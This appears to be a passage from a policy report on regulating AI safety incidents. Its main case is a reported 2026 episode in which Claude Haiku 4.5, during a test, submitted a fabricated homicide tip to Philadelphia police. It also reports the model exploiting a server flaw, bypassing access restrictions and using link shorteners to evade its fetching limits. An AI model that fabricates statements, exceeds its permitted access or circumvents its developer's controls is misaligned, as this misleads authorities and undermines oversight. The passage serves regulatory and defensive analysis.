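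These measures need testing too. Following RAND's comparison of past injury records, an AI regulator could check whether developers that do well on drills or detect planted incidents quickly later have fewer real escapes. With five developers the answer would be uncertain, but comparing teams within each company would give many more cases. The regulator should drop measures that don't predict escapes before companies learn to optimise for them.

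### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was running an automated test in which it invented tasks and carried them out on randomly chosen webpages, one of which had a police tip form. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, though the page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

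The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date they were told as 7 October, which was 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

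Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the episode and other kinds of unintended action. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its tool for fetching webpages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company told the agencies and the White House, and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

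That judgement seems fair, but Anthropic can't take credit for stopping the false tip, because the spam filter belonged to the website. If the filter had been less strict, detectives could have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist.

**Whether it was a critical safety incident.** The Illinois General Assembly defines the term as any of four events:

1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury;
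2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The false tip was none of these. Nobody took any weights, and nobody was hurt. Claude may have misled the police, but the law covers deception of the developer. The link-shortening cases come closer, because the model was getting around a limit Anthropic had set. Even if that counted as deception, it would be hard to argue that fetching a forbidden webpage materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, and any Haiku model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would fall outside the definition whatever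 it did.

The Illinois act was not yet in force in October 2026, but California's similar definition was. Anthropic therefore seems to have had no duty to report the tip as a critical safety incident. It deserves some credit for publishing the case anyway. A company that cared more about its reputation could have kept quiet, and the police would probably never have known.

**Which duty could have helped.** The table compares what a stronger plan could have done with what the California and Illinois laws require.

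| Duty | What it could have done | What the state laws require |
|---|---|---|
| A written procedure for each hazardous test | Prevented the tip by letting the model read pages but not send anything | Nothing this detailed |
| Approval before a model uses the live internet | Prompted someone outside the test team to ask what the model might send | A review before release or extensive internal use |
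| Routine checks of monitoring | Revealed that monitoring missed improper forms | Nothing specific between reviews |
| An outside audit | Found the gap, if the auditor sampled the test records | An annual compliance audit, in Illinois from 2028 |
| A duty to report incidents | Made the company tell the police and the state soon after discovery | Nothing, because the tip was not a critical safety incident |

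The written procedure would probably have made the most difference. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny quotes the company's report as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Because a list of forbidden actions fails whenever its author forgets one, the procedure should instead have listed what the model could do, such as opening and reading pages, and software between the model and the internet should have blocked everything else.

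That restriction would have made the test less realistic, because the model was supposed to practise completing tasks. The developer could have built copies of the websites and kept their forms from being sent anywhere. Copies take work to build and may behave differently from the real sites, but these drawbacks are minor compared with experimenting on a murder inquiry.

A compliance audit could easily have missed the problem, because an auditor who compared the test with its instructions might have found that the model broke none of the specific bans. An adequacy reviewer would have had to notice that the instructions were incomplete. Even then, the state laws focus a developer's framework on catastrophic risk, so a reviewer who kept strictly to the framework might have considered a false tip irrelevant. The tip is still relevant as a near miss, because a model that sends something it shouldn't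 to a police website could do the same at a hospital or a power company, where the result might be more serious.

Earlier detection would have required someone to look for the right thing, because a search for break-ins might not catch a polite lie in a public form. The developer could log everything its models send to outside websites during tests and have staff review a sample every week. Most entries would be harmless, but the log would be much shorter than a full record of the models' work.

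To improve disclosure, a law could require developers to tell any outsider affected by an unauthorised action within 72 hours of discovering it, and to send the regulator a quarterly list of all such actions. A short list would take less work than a full incident report for each trivial case. For each action, it should give the dates of the action, its discovery and the notice to the person affected. The 81 days in Philadelphia include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to tell the police, and a company would need different remedies for the two delays.

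After the incident, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Before access resumed, an outside reviewer could test this monitoring by having models submit 100 improper forms to dummy websites and counting how many it caught within a day.
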